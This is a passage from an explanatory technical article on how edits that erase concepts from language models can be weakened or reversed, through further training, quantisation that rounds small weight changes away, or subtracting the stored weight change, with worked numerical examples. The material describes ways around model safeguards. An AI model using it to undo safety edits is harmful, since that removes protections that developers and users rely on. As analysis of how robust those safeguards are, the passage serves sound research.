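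Language models may have the same weakness after gradient training, since gradient ascent leaves the underlying representations largely intact, according to Shankar and colleagues' survey. Later training may then only have to reconnect those representations to the model's output, which should take less training than learning the concept from scratch, though how much less would have to be measured for each method.

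An erasure can also weaken without further training. Glass and colleagues cite research in which quantising a model restored knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Quantisation saves memory by rounding weights to fewer possible values, which can cancel a small change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the quantised model stores only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.5.

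Quantisation would also break the projection edit's exact guarantee. Rounding the edited matrix from the example, [[1.28, −0.48], [−0.96, 0.36]], to the nearest half gives [[1.5, −0.5], [−1, 0.5]]. rᵀW′ is then (0.1, 0.1) instead of zero. Its length is about a tenth of what it was before the edit, so most of the edit survives in this case. Glass and colleagues consider quantisation a possible threat to closed-form edits but did not test it.

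### Storing and subtracting the change

Both kinds of edit fit in a small file. In the earlier example of 64 matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096, a projection edit can be stored as one shared direction r and one row vector rᵀW per matrix, a total of 266,240 numbers. At two bytes each, these take up about half a megabyte. Rank-16 adapters for the same matrices take up about 17 megabytes, and the matrices themselves about 2.1 gigabytes.

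Anyone who has the file containing the weight change can subtract it from the edited model. Publishing just the edited weights prevents this only if the original model is secret. If the original weights are public, a user can subtract them from the edited weights to recover the change, or download the original model. So neither method can keep a concept from people who have access to the unedited model.

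Subtracting the change is less straightforward after further fine-tuning. The measurements by Glass and colleagues suggest that a closed-form edit would still be almost entirely present in the weights, so a developer could subtract it. But if the fine-tuning had built another route to the behaviour, removing the edit would restore the original route and leave the model with both. For example, a model edited to be terse, then fine-tuned until it rambled again, might ramble more than the original once the developer removed the edit.
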